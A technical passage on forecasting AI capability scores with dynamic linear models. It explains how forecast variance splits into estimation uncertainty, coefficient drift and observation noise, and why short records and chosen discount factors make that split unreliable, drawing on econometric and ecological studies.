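Suppose that the coefficients follow a random walk and that the forecast is for a model with a stated amount of compute, so that the analyst knows F. In k steps, the coefficients will equal today's coefficients plus k further changes. The score will therefore be

y(t+k) = F'θ(t) + F'[w(t+1) + … + w(t+k)] + v(t+k)

The three terms are independent, so the forecast variance is the sum of their variances:

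Q(k) = F'CF + kF'WF + V

The first term is estimation uncertainty, the second is future drift and the third is observation variance. *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models*, lecture slides that follow West and Harrison's textbook, derives the same result for a single drifting level, where the forecast variance is C + kW + V.

In the running example, the level is 140, and after the first update the slope has a mean of 12.5 and a variance of 3.21. For a model with x = 2 released four steps later, the forecast is 165, and its variance splits as follows.

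| Part | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation uncertainty | 2² × 3.21 | 12.9 | 34% |
| Future drift | 4 × 2² × 1 | 16.0 | 42% |
| Observation variance | 9 | 9.0 | 24% |
| Total | | 37.9 | 100% |

The forecast's standard deviation is 6.2 points. Future drift contributes 16 squared points of variance, or 42% of the total, but removing it would lower the standard deviation only to 4.7 points and make the band 24% narrower. The two percentages differ because the band's width is proportional to the standard deviation, and standard deviations don't add the way variances do.

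The shares also depend on what the analyst wants to forecast. Observation variance counts when forecasting one model's score, but not when forecasting the expected score at x = 2, where future drift makes up 55% of the variance. For the average score of four models released on the same day, independent observation errors partly cancel and contribute 9/4 = 2.25 to the variance. All four models share the same slope, so averaging doesn't reduce estimation uncertainty or drift, and drift's share is 51%.

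Petris and colleagues note that the scores affect only the mean of such a forecast. The split of the variance therefore follows from the analyst's inputs, and a large drift share is not in itself evidence that the relation drifts. Whether V and W can be estimated reliably from the record is a separate problem.

### Longer forecasts and larger models

Only the drift term contains k, so drift's share of the variance rises with the length of the forecast and approaches 100%. In the running example, the share also rises with distance in compute, but only up to a limit. The table gives future drift as a share of total variance.

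| Steps ahead | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Limit for very large x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 15% | 19% | 24% |
| 4 | 25% | 42% | 49% | 55% |
| 8 | 40% | 59% | 65% | 71% |
| 20 | 62% | 79% | 83% | 86% |

The forecast variance includes the slope's drift variance multiplied by x², so drift grows with x relative to the observation variance, which stays at 9. The variance of today's slope estimate is also multiplied by x², so the ratio of drift to estimation uncertainty is the same at every x.

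The pattern across compute can reverse if the level drifts and the slope doesn't, because the drift term is then the same for every model while estimation uncertainty still grows with distance from the data. In the earlier case, the filter had to estimate both coefficients from a score at x = 1. If only the level drifts from then on, with a variance of 1 per step, drift's share of the forecast variance four steps ahead is 23% at x = 1, 15% at x = 2 and 10% at x = 3. The evidence on AI suggests that the level moves a good deal and the slope mostly stays constant, so drift may well make up a smaller share of the variance for models with extreme amounts of compute.

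When the level has its own drifting growth rate, the estimation term also grows with the forecast horizon. An error in the estimate of today's growth rate affects every future step, so after k steps it contributes k² times its variance. If that estimate has a standard deviation of 4 points a year, the error adds a standard deviation of 20 points to the five-year forecast. Future drift in the growth rate added 26.6 points under the rough estimate from the reasoning-model episode. Much of the width of a long-range band can therefore come from uncertainty about how fast capability is growing now.

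### Two meanings of "due to drift"

One way to check the 42% is to turn drift off, by setting W to zero throughout, and see how much the forecast variance falls. The slope's variance after the first score is then 2.77, so the forecast variance is 4 × 2.77 + 9 = 20.1, with a standard deviation of 4.5. That is a drop of 17.8, more than the 16 in the table.

The other 1.8 comes from past drift. One step of drift before the first update raises the slope's variance from 2.77 to 3.21, and at x = 2 this adds four times that difference to the forecast variance.

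"Due to drift" can therefore mean either of two quantities:

- Future drift, kF'WF, is the variance from changes that have yet to happen. Here it is 16, or 42% of the total.
- The total effect of drift is the forecast variance minus the variance of a fixed-coefficient model with the same V, prior and record. Here it is 17.8, or 47%.

The fixed-coefficient variance of 20.1 is the sampling noise, and the total effect of drift accounts for the rest of the forecast variance.

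The two measures are close here because the record has only one score, and the difference between them grows as more scores are added. The next table compares the same forecast after one score and after ten, with one score per step, all at x = 1.

| Part of the variance | After 1 score | After 10 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation uncertainty with fixed coefficients | 11.1 | 2.9 |
| Extra estimation uncertainty from past drift | 1.8 | 7.2 |
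| Future drift | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Observation variance | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Total | 37.9 | 35.2 |
| Future drift as a share | 42% | 45% |
| Total effect of drift as a share | 47% | 66% |

After ten scores, most of the estimation uncertainty would not exist if the slope had stayed fixed. An analyst who reports only the 45% attributes that part to a lack of data, although more older data would hardly reduce it.

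Analysts should report both future drift and the total effect. A forecaster can avoid future drift by choosing a nearer date. The total effect is the variance left out by assuming a fixed relation. After ten scores, that assumption gives a standard deviation of 3.5 points, compared with 5.9 under the drifting model. The total effect exceeds future drift by 7.2 in this case, and more scores from current models could reduce that part.

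The comparison measures what drift contributes only if both models use the same V. Someone who fits a fixed line to drifting data will usually estimate a larger V, because past drift inflates the residuals. If the fixed model in the one-score example had V = 12 instead of 9, its forecast variance would be 24, and the apparent effect of drift would be 13.9, less than future drift alone. This would still be a fair comparison of two published bands.

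### When future compute is uncertain

So far, the forecast has been for a stated amount of compute. In a forecast for a date, x is uncertain as well. Suppose that it has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so that actual compute typically lies within a factor of 1.6 of the central estimate, and that errors in x are independent of the slope. The variance of slope × x is

(mean of x)² × Var(slope) + (mean slope)² × Var(x) + Var(slope) × Var(x)

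Four steps ahead, the slope has a variance of 3.21 + 4 = 7.21. The first term is 4 × 7.21 = 28.9, which is the estimation uncertainty and drift already in the table. The second is 12.5² × 0.04 = 6.25 and the third is 0.29, so uncertainty about compute adds about 6.5. The total variance rises to 44.4 and the standard deviation to 6.7. Future drift's share of the variance falls from 42% to 36%, even though the slope drifts as much as before.

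A standard deviation of 0.2 in x is modest for a forecast several years ahead. Epoch AI's range for compute growth is fourfold to fivefold a year. If those limits lie one standard deviation either side of the centre, and the true rate is constant but unknown, the standard deviation of x reaches 0.2 after about four years. An error in a constant growth rate accumulates, so the variance it adds to x rises with the square of time, and the compute term can become as large as the drift term in long forecasts.

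Assuming that slope and compute are independent can understate the forecast variance. If better training methods attract investment, compute will tend to be high when the slope is steep. A correlation of 0.3 between the two would add another 8.1 to the variance, more than uncertain compute adds by itself. This amount comes jointly from drift, estimation uncertainty and compute, and no rule assigns it to any one of them. The best approach is to simulate slope and compute together and report the covariance on its own line.

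### Four parts in a study of stock returns

Dangl and Halling split forecast variance without knowing which predictors to use or how fast the coefficients drifted. They predicted monthly returns on the S&P 500 index from 13 candidate variables, including the dividend yield and inflation. With a constant term, these give 16,383 possible regressions. They ran each regression with several discount factors between 0.96 and 1.00, and weighted every version by how well it had predicted returns so far.

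When a forecast averages over several models, its variance is the average variance within the models plus the variance of their central forecasts around the overall average. Dangl and Halling applied this rule once to the choice of discount factor and once to the choice of predictors, which gives four parts:

1. observation variance, averaged over all the models
2. coefficient uncertainty, the average of F'RF, where R is the predicted variance of the coefficients
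3. disagreement between the forecasts from different sets of predictors
4. disagreement between the forecasts from different discount factors

Observation variance was by far the largest part. Dangl and Halling expected this at a one-month horizon, because random fluctuations in returns are large compared with the predictable component. In most periods, coefficient uncertainty made up more than half of the rest. Disagreement about predictors peaked in times of stress, such as the oil-price shocks of the 1970s, and disagreement about the discount factor was usually small. These proportions should not be applied to capability forecasts several years ahead, because drift has much longer to build up.

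The last part measures only how much the central forecasts differ when the analyst changes the drift setting. It is usually described as uncertainty about the degree of time variation in the coefficients, which is easy to mistake for drift itself. Coefficient uncertainty already includes drift, through the W in R = C + W.

In the running example, disagreement between the two versions of the model adds much less variance than future drift does. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to W = 1 and W = 0. After the first score, the two versions estimate the slope at 12.5 and 12.15, so their forecasts for x = 2 are 165.0 and 164.3. This disagreement adds a variance of 0.12, or 0.4% of the averaged model's total of 29.1. Future drift adds 16 under W = 1 and nothing under W = 0, so it contributes 8 on average, or 27% of the total. An analyst who mistook the disagreement for drift would wrongly conclude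 that drift hardly matters.

Catania and Nonejad ran a larger test with eDMA, their software for this kind of model averaging. They applied the same four-way split to 500 simulated observations, in which four coefficients moved at every step, and to quarterly US inflation. The table gives the average shares in per cent.

| Data | Observation variance | Coefficient uncertainty | Choice of predictors | Degree of time variation |
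|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with drifting coefficients | 64.12 | 34.24 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| US inflation | 65.70 | 13.21 | 19.93 | 1.16 |

In the simulated data, the coefficients never stop drifting, yet the share for the degree of time variation is 0.15%.

The variance from disagreement about the degree of time variation can shrink even when drift matters more. Byrne, Korobilis and Ribeiro (2016), in *On the Sources of Uncertainty in Exchange Rate Predictability*, applied the method to eight currencies with monthly data from 1977 to 2013. Observation variance was again the largest part and coefficient uncertainty the second largest. In forecasts one month ahead, the disagreement was visible throughout, and for the Japanese yen it sometimes exceeded a tenth of the variance that remained after removing observation variance. In forecasts twelve months ahead, it mostly disappeared after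 the first years. But at horizons beyond one month, Byrne and colleagues found that models with highly variable coefficients forecast better than those with constant or moderately variable ones. The disagreement faded as evidence accumulated about how fast the coefficients moved, so its fading does not show that they had stopped moving.

An analyst who forecasts AI progress by averaging over state equations faces the same problem. Suppose the analyst gives equal weight to a drifting level and a drifting growth rate, and both versions forecast 14 points of progress a year. Their central forecasts agree, so the disagreement part of the variance is zero. But in the earlier comparison, drift gave a five-year standard deviation of 4.5 points in one version and 26.6 in the other. Averaging the two variances gives a standard deviation of 19 points, all of it from variance within the models. The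 analyst should therefore show the two bands separately.

### What a discount factor decides in advance

Dangl and Halling's coefficient uncertainty combines C and W. With a discount factor, it seems easy to separate them, since R = C/δ. But then drift's share of the one-step coefficient variance is

W/R = 1 − δ

whatever the data. With δ = 0.8, for instance, drift's share is 20%. For the stock returns, models with δ = 0.98 held more than 80% of the weight for most of the record, and in those models drift is 2% of the coefficient variance one month ahead. No value on the grid would have allowed more than 4%. An analyst who chooses δ and then reports this share as a finding has only reported the choice.

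In longer forecasts, the share still depends only on δ and k. If the analyst holds W at its first value, as *Discounting* recommends, drift's share of the coefficient variance after k steps is

k(1 − δ) / (δ + k(1 − δ))

For δ = 0.8 and four steps this is 50%. Repeating the discount at every step would give 1 − δ⁴, or 59%.

With a long record, one drifting coefficient and every model at x = 1, the discount factor δ determines the whole split. *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models* shows that C then settles at (1 − δ)V. The one-step forecast variance is V/δ. Observation variance accounts for a share δ of it, estimation uncertainty for δ(1 − δ) and drift for (1 − δ)². For δ = 0.8, the shares are 80%, 16% and 4%. For δ = 0.95, they are 95%, 4.75% and 0.25%.

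Estimating V from the data doesn't solve this. In Dangl and Halling's equations, the variances of the coefficients and of their drift are both proportional to the current estimate of V. A run of large forecast errors raises that estimate and increases every part of the forecast variance by the same factor. For a given discount factor and set of predictors, the returns therefore don't affect how the variance divides between observation noise, estimation uncertainty and drift.

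### Letting the data weight the discount factors

The best reply to this objection is Dangl and Halling's practice of averaging over a grid of discount factors, which all start with the same weight. When a new observation arrives, the analyst multiplies each weight by the probability density that the corresponding model had given to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The data then influence the drift share, because discount factors that imply little drift lose weight if they predict badly.

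How well this works depends on how sharply the data distinguish between the discount factors. *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models* compares four of them on 115 monthly values of the dollar-pound exchange rate from 1975 to 1984. The table shows the weights implied by the reported log-likelihoods when all four factors start with equal weight.

| δ | Log-likelihood relative to δ = 1 | Weight | Drift's share of one-step coefficient variance |
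|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 2% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 3.62 | 63% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 2.89 | 31% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 4% | 30% |

The data are 37 times as likely under δ = 0.9 as under no drift, which is fairly strong evidence that the level moves. They are only twice as likely under δ = 0.9 as under δ = 0.8, although δ = 0.8 implies twice the drift share. So after almost ten years of monthly data, it is much clearer that the level drifts than how much it drifts. A single score provides far less evidence. In the running example, the new model beat its forecast by nearly two standard deviations, but its score is only 1.1 times as likely under W = 1 as under W = 0.

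The range of discount factors in the grid also affects the split. Catania and Nonejad's simulated data had an observation variance of 0.1, and their one-step forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.489. Observation noise therefore caused only about a fifth of the squared error, yet eDMA attributed 64% of the forecast variance to it, probably because the coefficients moved too fast for the grid. A rough calculation from the simulation's settings suggests that a discount factor of about 0.83 would have suited them, but the lowest in the grid was 0.90. A filter that follows the coefficients too slowly makes large errors, and when it estimates V from those errors, it attributes the missed drift to noise. If the lowest value in a grid gets much of the weight, the analyst should extend the grid before interpreting the split.

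Changing how the observation variance V is modeled can also shift variance between the parts. Catania and Nonejad's software has a second discount factor that lets V change over time. In their experiments, different pairs of discount factors could produce the same amount of coefficient movement. When V was held constant, the coefficients moved more to compensate. If newer AI models scatter more widely around the trend line than older ones, the extra scatter may therefore appear as drift in a dynamic linear model with constant V.

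Dangl and Halling also use one discount factor for all the coefficients in a model. They accept this simplification because theory gives little guidance on how fast each coefficient should move, and separate factors would multiply the number of models. For compute and capability, a single factor excludes the most plausible case, in which the level drifts and the slope barely changes. The weights also depend on how well each discount factor forecasts the next observation, so a factor that follows the level closely from one release to the next can get a high weight and still give a poor estimate of how far the relation will move in five years.

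Averaging over the grid in the exchange-rate example gives a drift share of 14%. An analyst who publishes such a figure should also list the share and weight for each discount factor, because 14% looks like a measurement, but the data support 20% nearly as well as 10%.

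## Whether the data can tell drift from noise

The split of a forecast's variance depends on V and W, so it can be no more reliable than the evidence for them. Noise and drift affect later scores differently. After a score that is high only because of noise, the next one tends to fall back, whereas after a real shift in the relation, later scores stay high. With enough data, an analyst could use this difference to estimate both variances. In a record as short as the one for AI, the difference is often smaller than the error in measuring it.

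### The traces of noise and drift

The simplest case has a wandering level and no regressor, so that each score is the current level plus noise. The change from one score to the next is then

y(t) − y(t−1) = w(t) + v(t) − v(t−1)

and its variance is W + 2V. Each noise term enters two successive changes with opposite signs, which gives those changes a covariance of −V. Changes further apart are uncorrelated. An analyst can therefore read V off the covariance, subtract 2V from the variance of the changes, and keep the remainder as W.

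In practice, the covariance is hard to measure precisely enough. With V = 9, the correlation between successive changes is −0.50 if the level never drifts, −0.47 if W = 1 and −0.41 if W = 4. Five years of quarterly scores give 20 changes, so the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.16, more than twice the gap between W = 1 and W = 4. Separating those two values by two standard errors would take about 500 changes. Maximum likelihood would need only about 50, because it also uses the slow wandering that builds up over many steps, but 50 quarters is more than twelve years. With 20 changes and a true W of 1, a rough 95% range for W runs from zero to almost 8.

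A drifting growth rate is harder still to detect. To remove the current growth rate, an analyst can take each change in the score and subtract the change that occurred one, two or three steps earlier. Wilkinson (2018), in *Bayes linear variance adjustment for time series*, proved that the average squares of these differences converge to three combinations of the variances:

| Gap between the two changes | Average square |
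|---|---|
| One step | 6V + 2W_L + W_g |
| Two steps | 4V + 2W_L + 2W_g |
| Three steps | 4V + 2W_L + 3W_g |

Here W_L is the drift variance of the level and W_g is the drift variance of its growth rate. The three equations determine the three unknowns, and W_g is the last average minus the middle one. The reasoning-model episode gave a rough estimate for W_g of 18 in yearly units, or about 0.28 in quarterly units. With that value, V = 9 and W_L = 1, the middle average is 38.6 and the last is 38.8. They differ by less than 1%, even though W_g is the variance that dominates a five-year forecast band.

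Wilkinson applied the method to 200 days of cola sales from an English wholesale depot and found that the sample estimates were unstable even with that much data. Combining the data with prior beliefs gave steadier results, but the data still raised the noise variance from a prior value of 25 to 171, well outside the range the prior allowed. Wilkinson treats a revision of that size as a warning about the prior.

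### How little one score reveals

The slope example shows how much uncertainty about W affects the attribution. The level is 140, the slope has a prior mean of 10 and variance of 4, V is 9, and a model with x = 1 beats its forecast by seven points. The goal is again to forecast the score of a model with x = 2, four steps later.

| W | Future drift as a share of variance | Standard deviation of the forecast | Likelihood of the score, relative to W = 0 |
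|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 16% | 5.0 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 42% | 6.2 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 71% | 9.5 | 1.36 |

Between the smallest and largest non-zero values of W, drift goes from a minor part of the variance to most of it, and the band nearly doubles in width. The score is only 1.36 times as likely under W = 4 as under no drift, so it gives little evidence for choosing between them.

The W that makes the score most probable is 36, which would imply very large swings in the slope, but the score is only about twice as likely under that value as under zero. If the score had been within 3.6 points of the forecast, the best-fitting W would have been zero. When the true W is 1, a miss that small occurs about two-thirds of the time. In that case, an analyst who chose W this way from one score would usually report no drift, and would otherwise often report far too much.

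### Estimates that pile up at zero

A longer record reduces this problem but does not remove it. When the scores happen to be a little smoother than the model expects, the likelihood would be highest at a negative drift variance, as Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, a set of replication notes, points out. Since a variance can't be negative, the software returns zero. Stock and Watson, in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, measured in 1998 how often this happens. They describe the amount of drift in a record of T scores by

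λ = T × √(W/V)

One score a quarter from March 2023 to September 2026 gives T = 14. With V = 9, λ is 4.7 for W = 1 and 9.3 for W = 4. The table gives the probability that an estimate is exactly zero. Of the two versions of maximum likelihood, one estimates the starting level as an unknown constant and the other averages over a probability distribution for it.

| λ | Likelihood, starting level estimated | Likelihood, starting level averaged | Stock and Watson's remedy |
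|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| 5 | 65% | 35% | 24% |
| 10 | 30% | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 2% | 1% |

Stock and Watson calculated these figures for long series, so they are only approximate for 14 scores. If they held exactly, a level drifting with W = 1 would produce an estimate of zero drift between about a third and two-thirds of the time. Formal tests for a stable relation are no more helpful at this length. They detect drift about a quarter of the time when λ is 4 and half the time when it is 7. Their detection rate exceeds 80% only when λ is above 14, which at W/V = 1/9 requires more than ten years of quarterly scores.

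The remedy in the last column starts from such a test instead of from the likelihood:

1. Fit the regression with constant coefficients.
2. Calculate a statistic that tends to be large when the coefficients move, such as the largest F statistic for a break at any date.
3. Look up the value of λ at which the observed statistic would be the median result.

The estimate is too high about as often as it is too low. In Stock and Watson's table for the break statistic, a value of 5.0 corresponds to a λ of about 4.2, which for 14 scores and V = 9 means W = 0.8. When there is no drift, the method still returns zero half the time, as it should. It is about as precise as the better version of maximum likelihood when drift is small, but less precise once λ passes about 10. Stock and Watson therefore recommend it mainly for cases where the stability tests are ambiguous, which probably include the AI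 record.

They tried it on 195 quarters of growth in US output per person, from 1947 to 1995, to see whether the trend growth rate had drifted. One version of maximum likelihood put the standard deviation of the quarterly change in that rate at zero, and the other put it at 0.04 percentage points. The remedy gave estimates between zero and 0.13, depending on which of six test statistics they used, and the 90% interval for the highest estimate ran from zero to 0.62. If the standard deviation is zero, trend growth is 1.8% a year throughout, but if it is 0.13, trend growth falls from about 2.3% in the 1950s to 1.4% in the early 1990s. Almost fifty years of quarterly data were not enough to tell whether that slowdown had happened.

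The method is also easy to get wrong. Estima recalculated the lookup table and found noticeably different values for the break statistic near the result in the output example. In *On a Standard Method for Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*, Buncic (2020) found that Holston, Laubach and Williams, whose model central banks use as a benchmark for interest rates, had applied the method to a misspecified equation and changed the break regressions that the lookup table assumes. Correcting both errors cut the estimated drift ratio from 0.040 to 0.013 for the United States and to exactly zero for the euro area, the United Kingdom and Canada. It also raised the estimated US natural rate by about one percentage point.

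Stock and Watson's theory requires a regressor without a trend, but log compute rises steadily. Their published tables therefore work for a drifting level but not for a drifting slope against log compute. For the slope, an analyst would have to simulate data using the actual compute figures and release dates, then build a new table from the results.

### When the noise variance goes to zero instead

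The estimate of V can also pile up at zero. The model then attributes all the scatter to real movement, and its estimate of the state follows the scores almost exactly.

Ecologists use the same class of models to track animals and populations, and Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016) showed in *State-space models’ dirty little secrets* that estimating the variances from the data often leads to poor estimates of the states. They simulated series of 100 observations with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. At each step, the state kept 70% of its previous value and received a random shock. They set the shocks' standard deviation at seven values from 0.01 to 1, simulated 200 series at each value, and estimated the variances and the states together. In 29.6% of all the series, the error in the estimated states was more than 50% larger than it would have been with the true parameters. These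 failures were most common when the noise was large relative to the shocks, which is when researchers most need such a model. Series of 500 observations still had problems.

When Auger-Méthé and colleagues then fixed the noise variance V at its true value and estimated only the other parameters, the share of badly inflated errors fell to 5.0%. This is the best evidence that an outside estimate of V is useful, but some of the remaining estimates were still far from the truth, and the simulation used the exact V, which no analyst has for real data.

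The failure rate doesn't carry over directly to AI forecasting. When a state keeps only 70% of its value from one step to the next, the effect of each shock fades quickly, so the state's movements resemble noise. Auger-Méthé and colleagues found fewer problems when the state was a random walk, as in the models for compute and capability. But their series were several times longer than the AI record.

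Psychologists have found much the same thing. Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, simulated repeated measurements of one person's mood or behaviour. Depending on the settings, maximum likelihood estimated one of the two variances as zero in 10% to 55% of the series, usually the measurement error variance. This still happened in almost 30% of longer series with 200 observations and almost 13% of those with 500. Schuurman and colleagues warn that a researcher who gets this result may wrongly conclude that measurement error doesn't matter.

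In their simulations, Bayesian estimation was more accurate in small samples. That is a reason to use it on AI data, but not to trust every Bayesian result. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues fitted their series with vague priors, the estimates no longer piled up at zero and most of the probability distributions had a single peak, yet the estimates were still biased. An analyst who sees an estimate of zero can at least tell that something is wrong. They suggest plotting the joint distribution of the two variances to find the problem when neither estimate is zero. If high values of one go with low values of the other, the data mainly determine their combined effect.

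Comparing noise estimates across similar series can also reveal when one is wrongly close to zero. Auger-Méthé and colleagues estimated how far 15 polar bears had moved under their own power, using a record of sea-ice drift that contained measurement error. For three bears, the model estimated that error to be close to zero, although these bears were on the same ice as the others. The model then overestimated how much energy they had spent. An analyst should be equally suspicious if a model fitted separately to several AI developers implies that evaluators measure one of them almost without error. Estimating a single noise variance for the whole group, as Auger-Méthé and colleagues propose for the bears, uses more data and avoids the problem.

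In work on growing populations, the average growth rate was often estimated well even though the variances were not. The centre of an AI forecast may similarly be more reliable than the width of its uncertainty band.

### Changing noise that looks like changing coefficients

So far V has been constant. If it changes, a model that assumes a constant V can show the change as drift in the coefficients. Macroeconomists argued about this in the early 2000s, after Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent fitted a regression with drifting coefficients and constant noise to US inflation, unemployment and interest rates. In their 2001 results, inflation became much more persistent in the 1970s, meaning shocks to it took longer to fade, and less persistent afterwards. Whether this drift was real mattered because the later fall in persistence might reflect better monetary policy.

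Christopher Sims and James Stock objected that shocks to the economy had been larger in some periods than in others. If the true coefficients had stayed constant while the shocks grew, the estimated coefficients would shift to compensate in a model that didn't allow for larger shocks. Stock charged in *Comment* that the specification "confuses changes in persistence with changes in volatility". Using simpler methods, he estimated that inflation's persistence had been high and roughly constant for 40 years.

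Sims added that filtered estimates move around even when the true coefficients are constant. A calculation for AI scores shows how the two objections combine. Suppose the true level never moves, but an analyst runs a filter with W = 1 and V = 9, which has a long-run gain of 0.28. The estimated level still wanders with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If the true noise variance rises to 25, for example because developers begin to use very different inference budgets, that standard deviation grows to 2.0 points. On a chart of the estimates, the relation would appear to have become less stable.

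In *Drifts and Volatilities*, Cogley and Sargent (2003) answered the critics with a model that let both the coefficients and the noise variances change. They also replaced the filtered estimates with smoothed ones. They found that the noise variances had changed a great deal, but much of their earlier evidence for drifting coefficients remained.

They also explained why their critics' tests had found no drift. They simulated data from their own model, in which the coefficients do drift, and applied a standard test for a break at an unknown date. For the three separate equations, the test detected the instability in only 11% to 17% of the samples. A variant of the test detected it in 71% of the samples for the inflation equation, and that variant also rejected constant coefficients on the real data. The failure to reject in the other cases was therefore weak evidence that the coefficients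 were stable.

The evidence that the coefficients moved is good, but how far they moved is much less certain. QuantEcon's online lecture *Drifts and Volatilities* re-estimated Cogley and Sargent's model on the same data, 168 quarters of three series. It confirms that both the noise and the coefficients changed, but it estimates the total drift variance at 0.077, compared with Cogley and Sargent's 0.047. This difference affects the estimated probability that the central bank responded more strongly to inflation in 1985 than in 1975, which is 92% in Cogley and Sargent and 74% in QuantEcon.

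With far fewer scores, an AI analyst can't expect to estimate a changing noise variance V and a changing slope together with any confidence. Discount factors don't solve this problem, because lowering the factor for one variance can have much the same effect as lowering the factor for the other. Catania and Nonejad advise users who let the noise variance change to fix the coefficients' discount factor at about 0.96 and keep the noise factor above 0.96. This stabilises the estimates, but it means the user decides in advance how much of the movement to attribute to the coefficients.

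A better approach uses each score's reported measurement variance and estimates only the part of V that comes from differences between AI models. Fitting the dynamic linear model twice, once with that part constant and once with a separate value for reasoning models, would show whether the estimated drift depends on assuming that part is constant.

### Compute and time rise together

In frontier AI data, unlike in most of these examples, training compute has grown so steadily that a model's compute and release date carry almost the same information. The scores of frontier models can therefore show how fast capability is rising, but not how much of the rise comes from compute and how much from better methods.

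Suppose frontier scores rise by 14 points a year while compute grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. If the slope β is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute, better methods must account for the other 14 − 0.65β points a year. That is 7.5 points if β is 10 and 1 point if β is 20. Both slopes fit the past equally well, and their forecasts differ only if the growth rate of compute changes.

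| Slope, points per tenfold compute | From compute, a year | From methods, a year | Total if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 10.75 |
| 20 | 13 | 1 | 7.5 |

After five years of slower compute growth, the two forecasts would be 16 points apart, more than a year of progress at the current rate. An analyst can't use the frontier trend to work out how a chip shortage or a limit on training runs would affect capability.

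How well a fixed slope can be estimated depends on how far models depart from the compute trend. If s is the standard deviation of log compute around its own trend in time, the slope from n models has a standard error of about

√V / (s × √n)

For 16 models and V = 9, this gives the following.

| Typical departure from the compute trend | s | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.3 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
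| Factor of 1.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Factor of 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Factor of 10 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

If the record-setters in a sample all used about as much compute as their rivals, that sample would belong near the top of the table. Adding older record-setters makes the series longer but doesn't help much with this problem, because they lie on the same trend.

Letting the coefficients drift makes it harder to tell a change in slope from a change in level. At x = 1, a rise of 2 in the slope looks the same as a rise of 2 in the level. A year later the frontier is at x = 1.65, where the slope change adds 3.3 points and the level change still adds 2. The 1.3-point gap is less than half the standard deviation of a single score, and both coefficients may have moved again by then.

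Stock and Watson find a similar limit even for regressors without a trend. They show that when several coefficients drift by small amounts, the analyst can estimate the overall scale of the drift from the data but has to assume how it divides among the coefficients. A statement such as "the slope drifted and the level did not" would therefore rest on an assumption about W unless the data come from models with a wide range of compute at each date.

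A real slowdown in compute would eventually provide the missing evidence. In the example, the predictions from slopes of 10 and 20 would diverge by 3.25 points a year. But a level drifting with W = 1 a quarter also moves by about 2 points in a typical year, and each score also has noise. Even an analyst who knew the starting level exactly would have to wait about three years before a single new score could separate the two slopes by two standard deviations. Averaging many scores would shorten the wait to about a year and a half at best, because it would remove the noise but not the drift.

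### Data that would separate them

The easiest improvement is to test small models as carefully as large ones. Suppose evaluators score two models each quarter, a frontier model and one trained with a hundredth of its compute. Both share the current level, so it cancels in the difference between their scores, and half that difference estimates the slope with a standard error of 2.1. Two years of such pairs reduce the standard error of the average slope to 0.75, enough to easily distinguish a slope of 10 from one of 20. Comparing one year's pairs with the next year's would also reveal a change of about 3 in the slope. However, the pairs must be comparable. If a developer trains its small model on the outputs of its large one, the small model benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own total, and the estimated slope will be too low.

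Training ladders avoid much of this. In a ladder, one developer trains several sizes of model with the same recipe, as Meta did with each of its LLaMA families. Suppose a ladder has four models, each a tenfold step above the last, and their scores scatter around its line with a variance of only 2 because they share a recipe. The slope then has a standard error of 0.6. Comparing this ladder with a second one, built a year later with that year's methods, would give the change in slope with a standard error of 0.9 and the change in average score with a standard error of 1 point. Ladders come closer than any other design to measuring drift directly. But each ladder reflects only one developer's methods, its largest model is usually well short of the frontier, and developers have little reason to publish ladders built with their current recipes.

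Repeating evaluations helps estimate V. Auger-Méthé and colleagues cite evidence from population surveys that several counts per visit can separate noise from real change better than a longer series of single counts. Retesting the same AI model captures only the measurement error in V, so evaluators also need to test several models of similar compute from the same period to estimate the rest.

Three such models a quarter for 14 quarters would determine V to within about 27%, without using any change over time. Averaging each quarter's scores would also reduce the noise. In Stock and Watson's terms, λ would rise from 4.7 to 8.1 when W = 1, and the probability of a zero estimate would fall from 37–67% to 19–42%. This works only if the errors in the three scores are independent, because averaging does not remove an error they share.

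An analyst without such data can take V from elsewhere, but an error of one point in V shifts W by two, because W is estimated by subtracting 2V from the variance of the changes in a wandering level. Suppose that variance is 19. If V is 9, W is 1, but an analyst who used only the published measurement variance, say 3, would get W = 13.

Even perfect data would leave uncertainty about W, because the analyst has to estimate it from a limited number of changes. If the level could be observed without noise, 14 quarters would give 13 changes, and the 95% interval for W would run from about half the estimate to 2.6 times it. Five yearly ladders with no measurement error would give only four changes and a wider interval. More models per quarter or more tests per model can't narrow this interval, which shrinks only as time passes, provided that the drift continues at the same rate.

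### Stating a prior and reporting a range

Since the record can't determine W, the reported attribution will largely depend on the analyst's prior. It is better to state that prior openly than to hide it in a discount factor or a software default. In the slope example, suppose an analyst considers W = 0.25, 1 and 4 equally likely. The score of 157 changes their probabilities only slightly, to 29%, 32% and 39%. Averaging over the three values attributes 57% of the forecast variance to future drift. With prior weights of 60%, 30% and 10% instead, the same calculation gives 41%. Neither set of weights is unreasonable, and the data doesn't favour either by much.

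The prior should also allow for zero drift. Buncic describes work on the natural rate by Berger and Kempa, who rewrote their model so that the standard deviation of the drift could be positive or negative. This puts zero in the middle of the range instead of at its boundary. If the data contain clear evidence of drift, the resulting distribution has one peak on each side of zero. Berger and Kempa found a single peak centred on zero, which suggested no drift in the component they were studying. An analyst of AI data could use the same check before reporting any drift share.

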